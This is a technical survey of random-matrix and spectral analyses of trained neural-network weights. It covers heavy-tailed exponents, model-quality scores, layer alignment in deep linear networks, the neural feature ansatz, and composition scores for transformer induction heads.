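- Bulk+spikes: outliers stand clearly apart from the bulk.
- Bulk-decay: the upper edge dissolves into a tail.
- Heavy-tailed: a power law describes the large eigenvalues.
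- Rank-collapse: the matrix loses rank as eigenvalues fall to zero.

Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models*, report that smaller and older networks have a size scale that separates signal from noise, while state-of-the-art networks have heavy-tailed spectra. They also produced all six phases in a miniature AlexNet by changing only the batch size. But batch size affects both the spectrum and the accuracy, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the heavy tail itself improves accuracy.

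### From eigenvalues to one score

The smaller the exponent α in the power law λ^(−α), the heavier the tail. A common way to estimate α is the Hill estimator. Sort the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and keep the first k. Then

α = 1 + k / Σ_{i≤k} ln(λ_i / λ_{k+1})

If the logarithms average 1, α is 2. If the retained eigenvalues are closer to the cutoff and the logarithms average 0.25, α is 5.

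WeightWatcher, an open-source tool by Martin, calculates such exponents layer by layer. A large α is supposed to indicate an undertrained layer. To score a whole model, one can average α over the layers, or average

α̂ = α log λ_max

Multiplying a matrix by a constant leaves α unchanged, but α̂ also depends on how large the weights are. α̂ approximates the logarithm of Σ λ_i^α, a sum that the largest eigenvalue tends to dominate.

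In 2021, Martin, Peng and Mahoney tested these scores on "model zoos", public collections of pretrained networks. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* repeats the test on image classifiers trained on ImageNet, using their original weights. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and test accuracy. A value of −1 means a lower score always goes with higher accuracy, as the theory predicts.

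| Original weights | Squared norm | α | α̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | −1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| ResNet | −1.00 | −0.70 | −1.00 |
| VGG | −0.90 | 0.95 | −0.98 |
| All three families | −0.88 | 0.54 | −0.87 |

The α̂ score and the squared norm (the sum of all squared weights) both ranked the models almost perfectly within each family, but the squared norm requires no power-law fit. The exponent α alone had a correlation with model quality of the wrong sign for the VGG models and for the pooled set, so the tail's shape seems to have contributed little to α̂'s ranking.

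Model size could explain much of the success. The networks in each of these families differ mainly in depth, and deeper ones are usually more accurate. Any quantity that changes steadily with depth would therefore rank them well. The samples are also small. With only four DenseNets, a random score would put them in the predicted order one time in 24.

The pattern held for an earlier generation of ResNet weights but not for newer ones. With the weights that the torchvision library offered in May 2026, the correlation for α̂ was only −0.20 among ResNets, and +0.53 across a wider set of families. The researchers suggest that heavy optimization for accuracy may have over-regularized these weights.

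### How α depends on the cutoff and the shape

Real spectra follow a power law over a limited range at best, so the choice of k changes the estimate of α itself, whereas for an exact power law it would affect only the precision. The change can be large even for a random matrix. For a large square matrix of independent Gaussian entries, keeping the top half of the eigenvalues gives α ≈ 2.1, which would suggest an excellent layer, while keeping the top tenth gives α ≈ 6.5, which would suggest a poor one.

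One reply is that nobody should fit a power law to a spectrum that clearly follows the Marchenko-Pastur law. Another is that choosing the cutoff at which a power law fits best makes the cutoff less arbitrary. But in a finite sample, the tails of some other distributions, such as the log-normal, are hard to distinguish from power laws.

The shape of the matrix also biases α. When α is estimated from the top half of the eigenvalues, it is about 3.5 for a random matrix with aspect ratio 1/4 and 2.1 for a square one, because the rectangular matrix's eigenvalues are less spread out. Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* that this makes well-trained rectangular layers look undertrained. One example is the 512 × 100 output layer of a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100.

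Their solution is to cut every weight matrix into overlapping submatrices of one fixed aspect ratio. For an ordinary linear layer, they pool the submatrices' eigenvalues and fit α to the result. They tested this correction in methods that use α to decide how to treat each layer:

- One method prunes layers with a large α more heavily. When it removed 80% of the weights of LLaMA-7B, the correction lowered perplexity from 96.0 to 79.4.
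- Another gives layers with a large α a higher learning rate. The correction raised a ResNet18's average accuracy from 79.03% to 79.35%.

These gains are evidence that α carries useful information about layers, though the improvement in training was small. Subsampling can also hide weak spikes. Halving both sides of a square matrix halves the strength of a typical spike but shrinks the noise only by a factor of √2. A spike 1.2 times as strong as the noise level would produce an outlier in the full matrix but not in the submatrix, where its relative strength would be 0.85, below the BBP threshold of 1.

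### SETOL

Martin and Hinrichs (2025) try to derive α and α̂ from statistical mechanics in *SETOL* (Semi-Empirical Theory of Learning). The theory is semi-empirical because its formulas take the measured spectrum of a trained layer as an input instead of predicting it from the training process.

The derivation starts from the classical student-teacher model, in which a student generalizes well if its weights overlap strongly with the teacher's. Martin and Hinrichs replace the model's weight vectors with matrices and consider one layer at a time. They write each layer's contribution to generalization, which they call its quality, as an integral over random matrices. In the limit of large matrices, they can evaluate this integral from the layer's spectrum.

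A central assumption of SETOL is that generalization depends on a smaller space of strongly correlated directions, the "effective correlation space". This leads to a condition for ideal learning based on the renormalization group, a method physicists use to simplify a system by averaging out its weakly correlated parts. SETOL applies one step of this method to a layer and uses the result to define a new measure of how close the layer is to ideal.

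The older empirical condition is α = 2, which Martin and Hinrichs regard as a likely boundary between generalization and overfitting, so a smaller α is better only down to 2. For a pure power law, the average eigenvalue also becomes infinite at α = 2, so a few very large eigenvalues dominate the total.

Martin and Hinrichs tested the theory on a three-layer perceptron and report excellent agreement with its key assumptions. They also found that α and the new condition agreed closely, both in this network and in large pretrained ones. This supports the claimed link between the two conditions, but it is weaker evidence that either one measures generalization, because both come from the same eigenvalues.

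### Correlation traps

In SETOL, "correlation traps" are also a sign that learning has gone wrong. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, looked for them in networks that grok, meaning that they fit the training data early but generalize only much later. When training continued long past that point, test accuracy fell again while training accuracy stayed near perfect. They call this phase anti-grokking.

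Prakash and Martin find traps by shuffling all the entries of a weight matrix, fitting the Marchenko-Pastur curve to the shuffled matrix and counting the eigenvalues well above the curve's upper edge. Shuffling destroys any learned arrangement but keeps the entries' values, so a trap typically comes from unusually large entries. In a 784 × 200 matrix, a single entry would have to be about 20 times the typical size to produce an outlier, and Prakash and Martin more often found several moderately large entries. A nonzero average entry can also produce one outlier. In the same matrix, an average of 5% of the entries' standard deviation would be enough.

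In all three of their experiments, the number of traps rose as test accuracy fell:

- A small network trained on 1,000 MNIST images had no traps after one million steps, near its best test accuracy. After ten million, its first layer had 7.5 on average. With weight decay it had only 2, and test accuracy fell less.
- A one-layer transformer learned to add numbers modulo a fixed number. Its average test accuracy was 97% during grokking, with no traps, and 68% during anti-grokking, with about five traps per matrix.
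- A GPT-2-style transformer that learned to combine facts followed the same pattern.

Traps might reflect the growth of the weights during very long training. Prakash and Martin tried to rule this out by perturbing the MNIST network to change its overall weight norm. The traps still appeared only in anti-grokking, but the norm was also highest then, at about 28 compared with 17 in the earlier phases, so the check doesn't fully rule out weight growth as the explanation.

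When Prakash and Martin removed individual traps by replacing them with random vectors, test accuracy usually fell further or barely changed, so the network had come to depend on some of the traps. They also found many traps in OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They treat these traps as a reason for further tests, not as proof of harmful overfitting, and warn against using trap counts as a universal score for quality or safety.

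### The High-Temperature Marchenko-Pastur model

Explaining why spectra predict quality requires a model of heavy-tailed spectra. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* proposes the High-Temperature Marchenko-Pastur (HTMP) distribution, which adds one parameter, κ, to the Marchenko-Pastur law.

For a Gaussian random matrix with M columns, the joint density of the eigenvalues of WᵀW contains a factor |λ_i − λ_j| for every pair, which makes very small gaps unlikely. HTMP replaces this factor with

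|λ_i − λ_j|^(κ/M)

and keeps κ fixed as M grows, so the repulsion between any two eigenvalues becomes very weak. The motivation is that structure in a matrix restricts its eigenvectors, and this reduces the repulsion. For example, the eigenvectors of a diagonal matrix are fixed, so its eigenvalues can vary independently and κ = 0. An unstructured 1,000 × 1,000 symmetric matrix has κ = 1,000. If its eigenvectors must instead combine those of a 10 × 10 and a 100 × 100 matrix, κ is only about 10.

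If the average eigenvalue is 1, the HTMP distribution has variance

q(1 + 2/κ)

The Marchenko-Pastur variance is q, so κ = 2 doubles it. For large λ, the density is proportional to

λ^(κ/(2q) + κ/2 − 1) e^(−βλ)

where β sets the scale. The exponential factor eventually cuts off the tail, so no single α describes it. On a logarithmic plot the curve keeps getting steeper, and a power-law fit depends on where it starts.

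The model reproduces all the phases for a fully connected layer of miniAlexNet trained with different batch sizes. The first three phases require only an infinite κ, which gives the Marchenko-Pastur law, and a covariance matrix that produces the spikes. For the others, κ falls from 5.5 to 1.9 and then to 0.001.

However, the measured gaps conflict with the proposed mechanism. If κ stays finite, the gaps in a very large matrix should look like those between independent values, but Thamm and colleagues found the strong repulsion of ordinary random matrices in nearly all the trained layers they tested. HTMP may still describe the histograms well, but weak repulsion can't be the reason in those networks.

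### The free-energy score

*Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* uses Bayesian statistics to derive a different score. The marginal likelihood of a network's learned features is the probability of the training targets, averaged over final-layer weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution called the prior. It is high if typical weights from the prior, applied to the features, would produce the targets.

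Suppose the network fits its targets exactly, using the smallest final-layer weights W that can do so. The features then drop out of the calculation, except for terms that are the same for every model trained on that dataset. With m outputs, the negative log-likelihood becomes the free-energy score

F = (c/2m) Tr(WᵀW) − (1/2m) log det(WᵀW) + ½ log(2π/c)

Lower values are better. The number c sets the scale of the prior, and a larger c favors smaller weights. The first term penalizes large weights, and the second penalizes eigenvalues near zero.

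The value of c that minimizes F is m/Tr(WᵀW). With this choice, F equals a constant plus

½ log(arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean of the eigenvalues)

This is smallest when all the eigenvalues are equal, so a flat spectrum scores best, whereas a heavy tail scores best under α. Although untrained, a random 1,024 × 256 matrix scores only 0.07 above the minimum, while a square random matrix scores 0.5 above it. The score therefore depends on the matrix's shape and makes sense only for comparing networks that already fit their training data.

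The paper's HTMP analysis also gives only limited support to the idea that heavy tails are good. It finds an optimal "heaviness" of κ/β = 2q/c. But the average eigenvalue in this model is κ/(2qβ) if the spectrum starts at zero, so this condition only requires the average to be 1/c. When the condition holds, F falls as κ rises. The paper calls a higher κ heavier because it compares spectra with the same β, and raising κ then also raises the average. At a fixed average, a higher κ brings the spectrum closer to the Marchenko-Pastur law.

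The score nevertheless did better than α̂ on recent torchvision models. Its rank correlation with accuracy was −0.71, but this figure excludes vision transformers and networks that apply dropout just before the final layer.

| Weights available in May 2026 | Free energy | α̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Other image classifiers | −0.71 | 0.53 |
| Models with dropout | 0.00 | −0.45 |
| Vision transformers | 0.14 | 0.07 |

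The researchers suggest that dropout prevents complex correlations from forming in the final layer, and that splitting a vision transformer into features and a final layer may be too crude. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after the failures. One could test them by training the same network with and without dropout.

For language models, the correlation was −0.66 across six Pythia models, tested on predicting the last word of a passage, and −0.77 across six Qwen3.5 models, tested on a broad set of exam questions. These models have more outputs than features, so the researchers used a version of the score based on WWᵀ. The derivation also requires a model to fit its training data exactly, which language models don't do.

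Six models are too few for a firm conclusion. If the score were unrelated to accuracy, correlations at least this strong in either direction would occur about 18% of the time for Pythia and 10% for Qwen3.5. The Pythia models range from 410 million to 12 billion parameters and the Qwen3.5 models from 2 billion to 397 billion. Larger models in a family usually perform better, so a useful score would have to predict accuracy better than the parameter count does.

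The researchers also followed single networks during training. For a ResNet50, the correlation between F and the test loss was 0.93 on CIFAR-100 and 0.98 on CIFAR-10. However, they set c from the weights at the epoch with the lowest test error, which requires test data. This choice partly produces the correlation by construction, because for a fixed c, rescaling W minimizes F when Tr(WᵀW) = m/c, which is the value of the trace at that epoch. When they recalculated c from the weights at every epoch, the correlation was very poor. The problem is less serious for the Pythia models, where both ways of setting c worked.

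### Predicting quality and explaining it

If a large α reliably identifies layers that can tolerate more pruning, engineers can use it without knowing why it works. But an explanation should also predict what would happen if the spectrum alone changed, and correlations across a model zoo can't establish that.

In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, Batterman and Woodward (2025) argue that any explanation of generalization must include the structure of the data. For example, natural images have similar statistics at different scales and correlations that involve many pixels at once. A network that exploits these regularities may fail on data that lack them. The weights' spectrum might reflect what the network has learned about such data, but a score based on the spectrum doesn't show which regularities the network uses or whether new data will share them.

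Spectral scores also do not depend on the singular directions. If we kept every singular value of a trained network but replaced the input and output directions of each layer with random ones, α, α̂ and F would not change, but accuracy would fall to the level of guessing. Spectral scores can therefore work only among networks whose directions training has already arranged well, and only while the training method keeps the spectrum and those directions linked in the same way.

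## How the layers of a trained network depend on one another

How much two layers amplify their input together depends on their alignment. Suppose two 2 × 2 matrices each have singular values 3 and 1, and let β be the angle between the strong output direction of the first and the strong input direction of the second. The mean squared singular value of their product is

41 cos²β + 9 sin²β

If the two directions coincide, the product has singular values 9 and 1, and their mean square is 41. With a quarter turn between the layers, both singular values are 3 and the mean square is 9. A random rotation gives a mean square of 25 on average. The free prediction is also 25, because each matrix has a mean squared singular value of 5 and these means multiply when the matrices are free.

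The difference grows with depth. Ten aligned layers of this kind multiply one direction by 59,049 and the other by 1, while ten layers with a quarter turn between neighbors multiply both by 243.

### Alignment in deep linear networks

In a network without nonlinearities, f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₁x, we can work out exactly how training aligns the layers. Let M be the derivative of the loss with respect to the whole product W_L ⋯ W₁. The gradient for layer l is then

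Γ_l = (W_L ⋯ W_{l+1})ᵀ M (W_{l−1} ⋯ W₁)ᵀ

and the gradients of neighboring layers satisfy

Γ_l W_lᵀ = W_{l+1}ᵀ Γ_{l+1}

because both sides equal (W_L ⋯ W_{l+1})ᵀ M (W_l ⋯ W₁)ᵀ. Under gradient flow, each W_l changes at the rate −Γ_l. It follows that W_l W_lᵀ and W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} change at the same rate, so their difference

W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} − W_l W_lᵀ

stays constant throughout training. *On the Optimization of Deep Networks* (2018) is the usual source for this conservation law.

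The eigenvectors of W_l W_lᵀ are the output directions of layer l, and those of W_{l+1}ᵀW_{l+1} are the input directions of the next layer. Theorists call the two layers balanced if these two matrices are equal. Balanced layers have the same nonzero singular values, and the output directions of each layer match the input directions of the next. If two balanced layers each have singular values 3 and 1, their product therefore has singular values 9 and 1. Layers that start balanced stay balanced during training.

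Ordinary random initialization is not balanced. For square layers with entry variance 1/n, the eigenvalues of both terms initially lie between 0 and 4, so those of the difference lie between −4 and 4, and gradient flow keeps them there. If training raises one singular value of layer l to 10, the next layer must multiply the matching output direction by a factor between √96 and √104, or 9.8 and 10.2. For a singular value of 2.5, the factor can be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.2, which constrains the next layer very little. Therefore, only strongly learned directions have to line up from layer to layer.

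Starting from very small weights makes the imbalance negligible compared with what training adds. Weight decay removes it even for larger initial weights. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) uses an earlier result that the imbalance shrinks like e^(−2λt), where λ is the weight decay and t is training time. With λ = 0.01, it halves about every 35 units of training time. This result applies to any two matrices that the network multiplies with no nonlinearity between them, even if the rest of the network is nonlinear.

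Training on classification can also align the layers without weight decay. If a linear network can separate two classes perfectly, the logistic loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, so any fixed imbalance eventually becomes negligible by comparison. Ji and Telgarsky (2018) proved in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks* that each weight matrix, divided by its norm, approaches a rank-one matrix whose output direction aligns with the next layer's input direction.

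### How each direction grows

The alignment also determines how fast the network learns. Suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, the layers are balanced, and the network's singular directions already match those of the linear function it has to learn. Each direction, or mode, then evolves independently. If the target has singular value s in some mode and every layer has gain a, the network's gain is u = a^L, and gradient flow on the squared error gives

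da/dt = a^(L−1) (s − u)

du/dt = L u^(2−2/L) (s − u)

*An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning* (2018) states the second equation for any depth and traces it to work by Saxe and colleagues in 2013. With a single layer, the factor u^(2−2/L) equals 1, and all modes approach their targets at the same rate. With two layers, the growth rate is proportional to u, so a weak mode grows slowly at first and then speeds up. Starting from u = 0.001, modes with s = 2, 1 and 0.5 reach half their final strength at times 1.9, 3.5 and 6.2. With three layers, the mode with s = 1 reaches half strength at time 9.1. Because the modes grow at different times, the loss shows the long plateaus and sudden drops that *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) describes.

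*Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) shows that once the singular directions have stopped moving, the singular values alone describe the training dynamics. Randomly initialized networks don't start in this special case. In the 2018 experiments, they lagged behind the formula while their modes aligned with those of the data. Deeper networks took longer to align, and finished only around the time the singular values rose. Alignment and growth therefore overlap, so the singular values alone don't fully describe training.

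Only a small part of the conservation law holds in nonlinear networks. In a ReLU network without biases, the argument works only for the diagonal entries of the difference, so gradient flow conserves each neuron's sum of squared outgoing weights minus its sum of squared incoming weights. In a layer of width 512, this fixes 512 of the 131,328 independent entries and leaves the alignment of the singular directions mostly unconstrained. Adam does not conserve even these diagonal entries, because it rescales the gradient.

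### Solving for all layers together

For nonlinear networks, Tensor Programs and DMFT replace the conservation law with a set of equations for all the layers at once. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) describes each layer by two kernels. The forward kernel F_l is the product of a neuron's activations at two training times, averaged over the layer's neurons. The backward kernel B_l is the same average for the backpropagated errors g_l. With several examples, each kernel also has an entry for every pair of examples, but one example is enough to show how the equations work.

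Let z_l be the error signal that arrives from the layer above, so that g_l = φ′(h_l) z_l. Let e(s) be the target minus the output at time s, and let γ again be the output multiplier. A typical neuron in layer l obeys

h_l(t) = u_l(t) + γ ∫₀ᵗ [R_{l−1}(t, s) + e(s) F_{l−1}(t, s)] g_l(s) ds

z_l(t) = r_l(t) + γ ∫₀ᵗ [Q_l(t, s) + e(s) B_{l+1}(t, s)] x_l(s) ds

The terms u_l and r_l are independent Gaussians with covariances F_{l−1} and B_{l+1}. They are what the initial weights would contribute if the forward and backward passes used unrelated matrices. The terms with e(s) come from the weight updates.

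The response functions R_{l−1} and Q_l contain the rest of the dependence between layers. They are the corrections from the Tensor Programs multiplication rule for the forward and backward passes, and with γ = 1 the equations reproduce the infinite-width limit that Yang and Hu derived. (The same functions appear in the outlier condition of Lauditi and colleagues.)

No layer can be solved before the others, because the preactivations of layer l depend on the forward kernel of the layer below, which depends on errors passed down through layer l. Bordelon and Pehlevan therefore guess all the kernels, sample many neurons from the equations, compute new kernels from the samples, and repeat until the kernels stop changing. With P examples and T time steps, the computation grows like P³T³, so doubling the number of time steps requires eight times as much computation. This is still far less than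 the exact nonlinear calculation of Yang and Hu requires.

In a tanh network with three hidden layers of 2,500 neurons, trained on ten CIFAR-10 images, the theory matched the distribution of preactivations before and after training and the kernels of every layer. In networks of other widths, the kernels agreed almost perfectly with the theory when each layer had about 500 neurons or more.

Setting the response functions R and Q to zero amounts to treating W and Wᵀ as independent. In a linear network with five hidden layers, trained on 100 examples with γ = 1, this approximation did not match the actual loss, while the full theory remained accurate. The approximation works near initialization and in the kernel regime, where layers have barely adjusted to one another.

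A linear network with one hidden layer shows how the two regimes connect. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the target has length y, the length Δ of the remaining error satisfies

dΔ/dt = −2 √(1 + γ²(y − Δ)²) Δ

For γ = 0, the error decays at a constant rate of 2, as in the kernel regime. With γ = 1 and y = 3, the rate rises from 2 to 6.3 as the layers align along the target. The 1 under the root comes from the random initial weights. For very large γ it becomes negligible, so the equation approaches the growth law of balanced two-layer networks.

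Bordelon and Pehlevan acknowledge that their derivation is not fully rigorous and that the theory may fail if the number of examples or steps grows with the width. Where the theory holds, averages over neurons can describe how several layers influence one another, if one solves for the whole training history.

### Resampling the weights of a trained network

If the kernels determine what a wide network does, its neurons' particular weights should be replaceable. Two networks with the same forward kernel have activations with the same lengths and angles, so a rotation maps one network's activations onto the other's. The next layer's weights must undergo the same rotation, or that layer would amplify the wrong directions.

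Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2024), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, propose that layers depend on one another only through this rotation. In their "rainbow" model, all networks trained on the same task share a distribution of weights. Each neuron's incoming weights are drawn independently from this distribution after it is rotated to match the previous layer's activations. In the Gaussian version, the distribution has mean zero, so its covariance contains everything the layer has learned.

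They tested the Gaussian version by building new networks from a trained one:

1. Estimate each layer's weight covariance, which is WᵀW divided by the number of neurons.
2. Draw a new first layer at random with the estimated covariance.
3. Pass the training images through it and find the rotation that best matches the new activations to the trained network's. If the cross-covariance between the two sets of activations is USVᵀ, the best rotation is UVᵀ.
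4. Rotate the next layer's covariance accordingly, draw new weights, and repeat for the remaining layers.

The networks had seven hidden layers and were scattering networks, which use fixed wavelet filters to detect spatial patterns and learn only how to combine the resulting channels. On CIFAR-10, the widest trained network reached 92% accuracy. Its resampled version reached 85%, or 89% with a retrained output layer. The resampling replaced every hidden neuron, so most of the accuracy must come from the covariances and the alignment between layers. The comparison with unlearned features is less clear, because most fixed convolutional kernels stay below 83% but Guth and colleagues cite one that reaches 90%.

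To produce this result, the procedure needs the directions of each covariance and the activations used to align them, as well as the singular values. The covariances explain most of the outliers. Removing the estimated covariance from the trained weights left only 2, 4 and 8% of the eigenvalues in layers 2, 4 and 6, respectively, outside the Marchenko-Pastur range, compared with more than 25% in layer 6 before the removal.

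Training also changed the weights in a surprisingly simple way. Each weight matrix stayed close to

W(t) ≈ W(0) C(t)^(1/2)

where C(t) is the layer's covariance at time t, relative to the initial weights. Training stretched the initial weights along a small number of directions, starting with the most important ones, but hardly changed the neurons' positions relative to one another. If it stretches only one direction v, by a factor of 1 + θ, the result is W(0)(I + θvvᵀ). This is the dependent spike that produced an outlier below the classical BBP threshold.

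If the Gaussian model were exact, one could replace all the neurons with new random draws, so no neuron would have a special role. That appears to be nearly true of wide scattering networks trained on CIFAR-10, but the approximation gets worse in narrower networks, and Guth and colleagues found it inadequate for scattering networks trained on ImageNet at practical widths. They note that some neurons in ImageNet networks respond to recognizable objects, which is hard to reconcile with a single Gaussian population. A mixture of several populations might work better.

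The broader claim that a rotation accounts for all the dependence between layers has only partial support. Guth and colleagues checked that the covariances rotate as predicted in networks with three hidden layers, but they didn't check the higher moments of the weights. As the width of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet increased, the activations of most layers became more similar after rotation, but in the last few layers the remaining error was about as large as the activations.

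### The neural feature ansatz

The rainbow model takes each layer's covariance from a trained network and doesn't explain why it has the value it does. The neural feature ansatz proposes a formula for it. The ansatz, which *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) introduced, relates a layer's weights to the gradients of the network's output f with respect to the layer's input:

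W_lᵀW_l ∝ (M_l)^α,  with M_l = (1/P) Σ_i ∇f(x_i) ∇f(x_i)ᵀ

The matrix M_l is the average gradient outer product. Its eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which a small change to the layer's input affects the output most. The gradients pass back through every later layer, so the ansatz relates a layer's singular values and input directions to the computation in the layers after it. Simon and colleagues list the ansatz among the simple empirical laws of deep learning, alongside the edge of stability.

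In balanced linear networks, the ansatz follows from alignment. The gradient matrix of the first layer is JᵀJ, where J = W_L ⋯ W₁. When the layers are balanced, JᵀJ = (W₁ᵀW₁)^L, so W₁ᵀW₁ is the gradient matrix raised to the power α = 1/L, as Tansley and colleagues proved. For two layers, α is 1/2, the value researchers commonly use.

The pair of 2 × 2 matrices shows why alignment is necessary. When the layers are aligned, JᵀJ has eigenvalues 81 and 1. Their square roots are 9 and 1, the eigenvalues of W₁ᵀW₁. With a quarter turn between them, both eigenvalues of JᵀJ are 9, but those of W₁ᵀW₁ are still 9 and 1, so no power of JᵀJ is proportional to W₁ᵀW₁.

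Tansley and colleagues tested the exponent on networks with several linear layers of width 64, followed by one ReLU layer. The inputs had 20 coordinates, and the target depended on five directions. They measured the cosine similarity between W₁ᵀW₁ and the gradient matrix for the linear part raised to the power α. With balanced initialization, the similarity was highest at α = 1/L, as predicted. With ordinary initialization, the peak was at 1/L only with enough weight decay, and deeper networks took longer to reach it. In one network with five linear layers, the similarity at α = 1/5 rose from 0.915 to 1.000 during training.

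Cosine similarity is a lenient measure here, as the starting value of 0.915 shows. Matrices of the form WᵀW have no negative eigenvalues, so their cosine similarity can be high even when they are unrelated. If the two Ws were independent 64 × 20 Gaussian matrices, the similarity would be about 0.75. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024), which includes experiments with networks trained on modular addition, notes that the similarity is typically high but below 1, and depends on the initialization, architecture, data and training procedure.

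A small ReLU network provides a counterexample. Suppose the target is max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0), with inputs spread equally over the four quadrants. A network with two hidden neurons and no biases can represent it with W₁ equal to the identity matrix, and the only alternatives rescale or reorder the neurons. The off-diagonal entries of W₁ᵀW₁ are therefore zero. But half the inputs have a positive x₁, half have a positive x₂ and a quarter have both, so the gradient matrix is

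¼ [ 2, 1 ]
  [ 1, 2 ]

Every positive power of this matrix has nonzero off-diagonal entries, so the ansatz fails for every α, even though the network is perfect. Yet the cosine similarity with the identity matrix at α = 1/2 is 0.97. Similarities in trained networks can therefore be high even when the ansatz fails.

Adding a third hidden neuron with input weights (1, 1) and output weight zero changes W₁ᵀW₁ to four times the gradient matrix, so the ansatz holds with α = 1. The network still computes the same function, so whether the ansatz holds depends on which of many equivalent sets of weights training finds. The gradient matrix also does not measure accuracy, since adding a large constant to a perfect network's output ruins its predictions but leaves its gradients unchanged.

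The original paper's theorem for deep nonlinear networks assumes that the backward weights are independent of the forward ones. Bordelon and Pehlevan found that this assumption fails once the network learns features, which is the case the ansatz is supposed to describe. The theorem therefore can't explain why the ansatz works as well as it does in trained networks.

*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) proposes an alternative that needs neither independence nor alignment. If a network trains with weight decay λ until its gradient vanishes, the loss and the weight decay must pull equally hard on every weight:

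λW = −(1/P) Σ_i δ_i x_iᵀ

Here x_i is the layer's input for example i, and δ_i is the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's preactivations. Multiplying by Wᵀ gives

WᵀW = −(1/λP) Σ_i (Wᵀδ_i) x_iᵀ

The vector Wᵀδ_i is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input. The formula is exact for any layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, including layers of nonlinear networks, but only if the network is trained with weight decay to full convergence. All layers must satisfy it together, because x_i depends on the earlier layers and δ_i on the later ones. To predict one layer's spectrum from the formula, we would therefore have to solve for the other layers too.

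## Describing an algorithm that uses several layers

Language models can continue a pattern that has occurred only once in a text. If the unfamiliar name "Zelda Quint" appears early and "Zelda" appears again later, a model will usually predict "Quint" next. Transformers can do this with an induction head, an attention head that depends on another head in an earlier layer. The algorithm is simple and well understood, but no single weight matrix contains it, so it is a good test of whether spectra and averages over neurons can describe a computation that runs through several layers.

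### How an induction head works

A transformer stores one vector of length d for each token, and each block adds its output to these vectors. The running totals form the residual stream. An attention head moves information from one position to another. If x_s is the vector at position s, the head adds

Σ_s a_ts W_OV x_s

to the vector at position t. The matrix W_OV is the product of the head's attention-output and value matrices. The attention weights a_ts are positive and sum to 1. A softmax computes them from scores proportional to

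x_tᵀ W_QK x_s

where W_QK combines the query and key matrices. In GPT-2 Small, d is 768 and each head has an inner dimension h of 64, so W_OV and W_QK are 768 × 768 matrices of rank at most 64.

Completing the name takes two steps:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. It adds a mark, W_OV x_Zelda, to the vector for "Quint".
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the second "Zelda" with the marks at all earlier positions. It attends to the position with the matching mark and copies the token there, "Quint", to the output.

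The score for this match contains the term x_Zeldaᵀ W_QK W_OV x_Zelda, where W_QK belongs to the induction head and W_OV to the previous-token head. The algorithm works if this product of matrices from two layers gives a high score when the two tokens are the same and a low score otherwise. Researchers call this key composition because the earlier head's output enters the later head's keys. In query and value composition, it enters the later head's queries and values, respectively.

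In a replication for *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research checked this description in two-layer attention-only transformers. Scherlis replaced a head's attention weights with an idealized pattern and measured how much of the head's contribution to the loss remained. Attending only to the previous token preserved 99% of the previous-token head's contribution. A simple matching rule preserved about 65% of the induction head's contribution. Allowing the rule to match two tokens in a row added another 10%, so even this well-understood head does more than the simple algorithm.

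The two kinds of head also develop together. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), transformers learned an artificial task that requires matching and copying. At step 120, no head had a noticeable score for either role. By step 200, the loss had dropped, and the first-layer heads attended to the previous token while the second-layer heads attended to the token after the match. This makes sense if neither kind helps much without the other.

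### Finding connections in the weights

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues proposed a way to detect such connections without running the model. Let B be the earlier head's W_OV, and let A be the matrix that the later head applies to the residual stream. For key composition, A is W_QK. The composition score is

‖AB‖ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If A has singular values a_i and input directions v_i, and B has singular values b_j and output directions u_j, then

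‖AB‖² = Σ_i Σ_j a_i² b_j² (v_i·u_j)²

If the directions are unrelated, each squared cosine averages 1/d, so the score is about 1/√d, or 0.036 for d = 768. This baseline doesn't depend on the singular values. It follows from the free prediction for the mean squared singular value of a product, so the score measures a dependence between layers that is not present in either layer's spectrum. For the earlier pair of 2 × 2 matrices with singular values 3 and 1, the baseline is 0.71. The score is 0.91 if the strong directions coincide and 0.42 if they are perpendicular.

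In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tested the composition score on GPT-2 Small, using a circuit that other researchers had worked out by experiment. The model reads a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" and should predict "Mary". Duplicate-token heads detect the repeated name, inhibition heads turn this into a signal to avoid that name, and mover heads copy the other name. The composition scores of the full matrices did not reliably distinguish connected pairs of these heads from random pairs.

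The researchers then split each head's matrix into its 64 rank-one singular components and scored each one separately. When paired with the mover head, one component of an inhibition head scored five standard deviations above the inhibition head's average. A duplicate-token head connected to the inhibition heads through two components.

A calculation suggests why splitting the matrix helps. If two heads each have 64 equal singular values and share exactly one direction, the score for the full matrices is 0.039, barely above the baseline of 0.036, because the other directions dilute the match. Scoring only the shared component of the earlier head against the whole later head gives 0.125. A small rise in the full score is hard to detect if trained heads also overlap for unrelated reasons.

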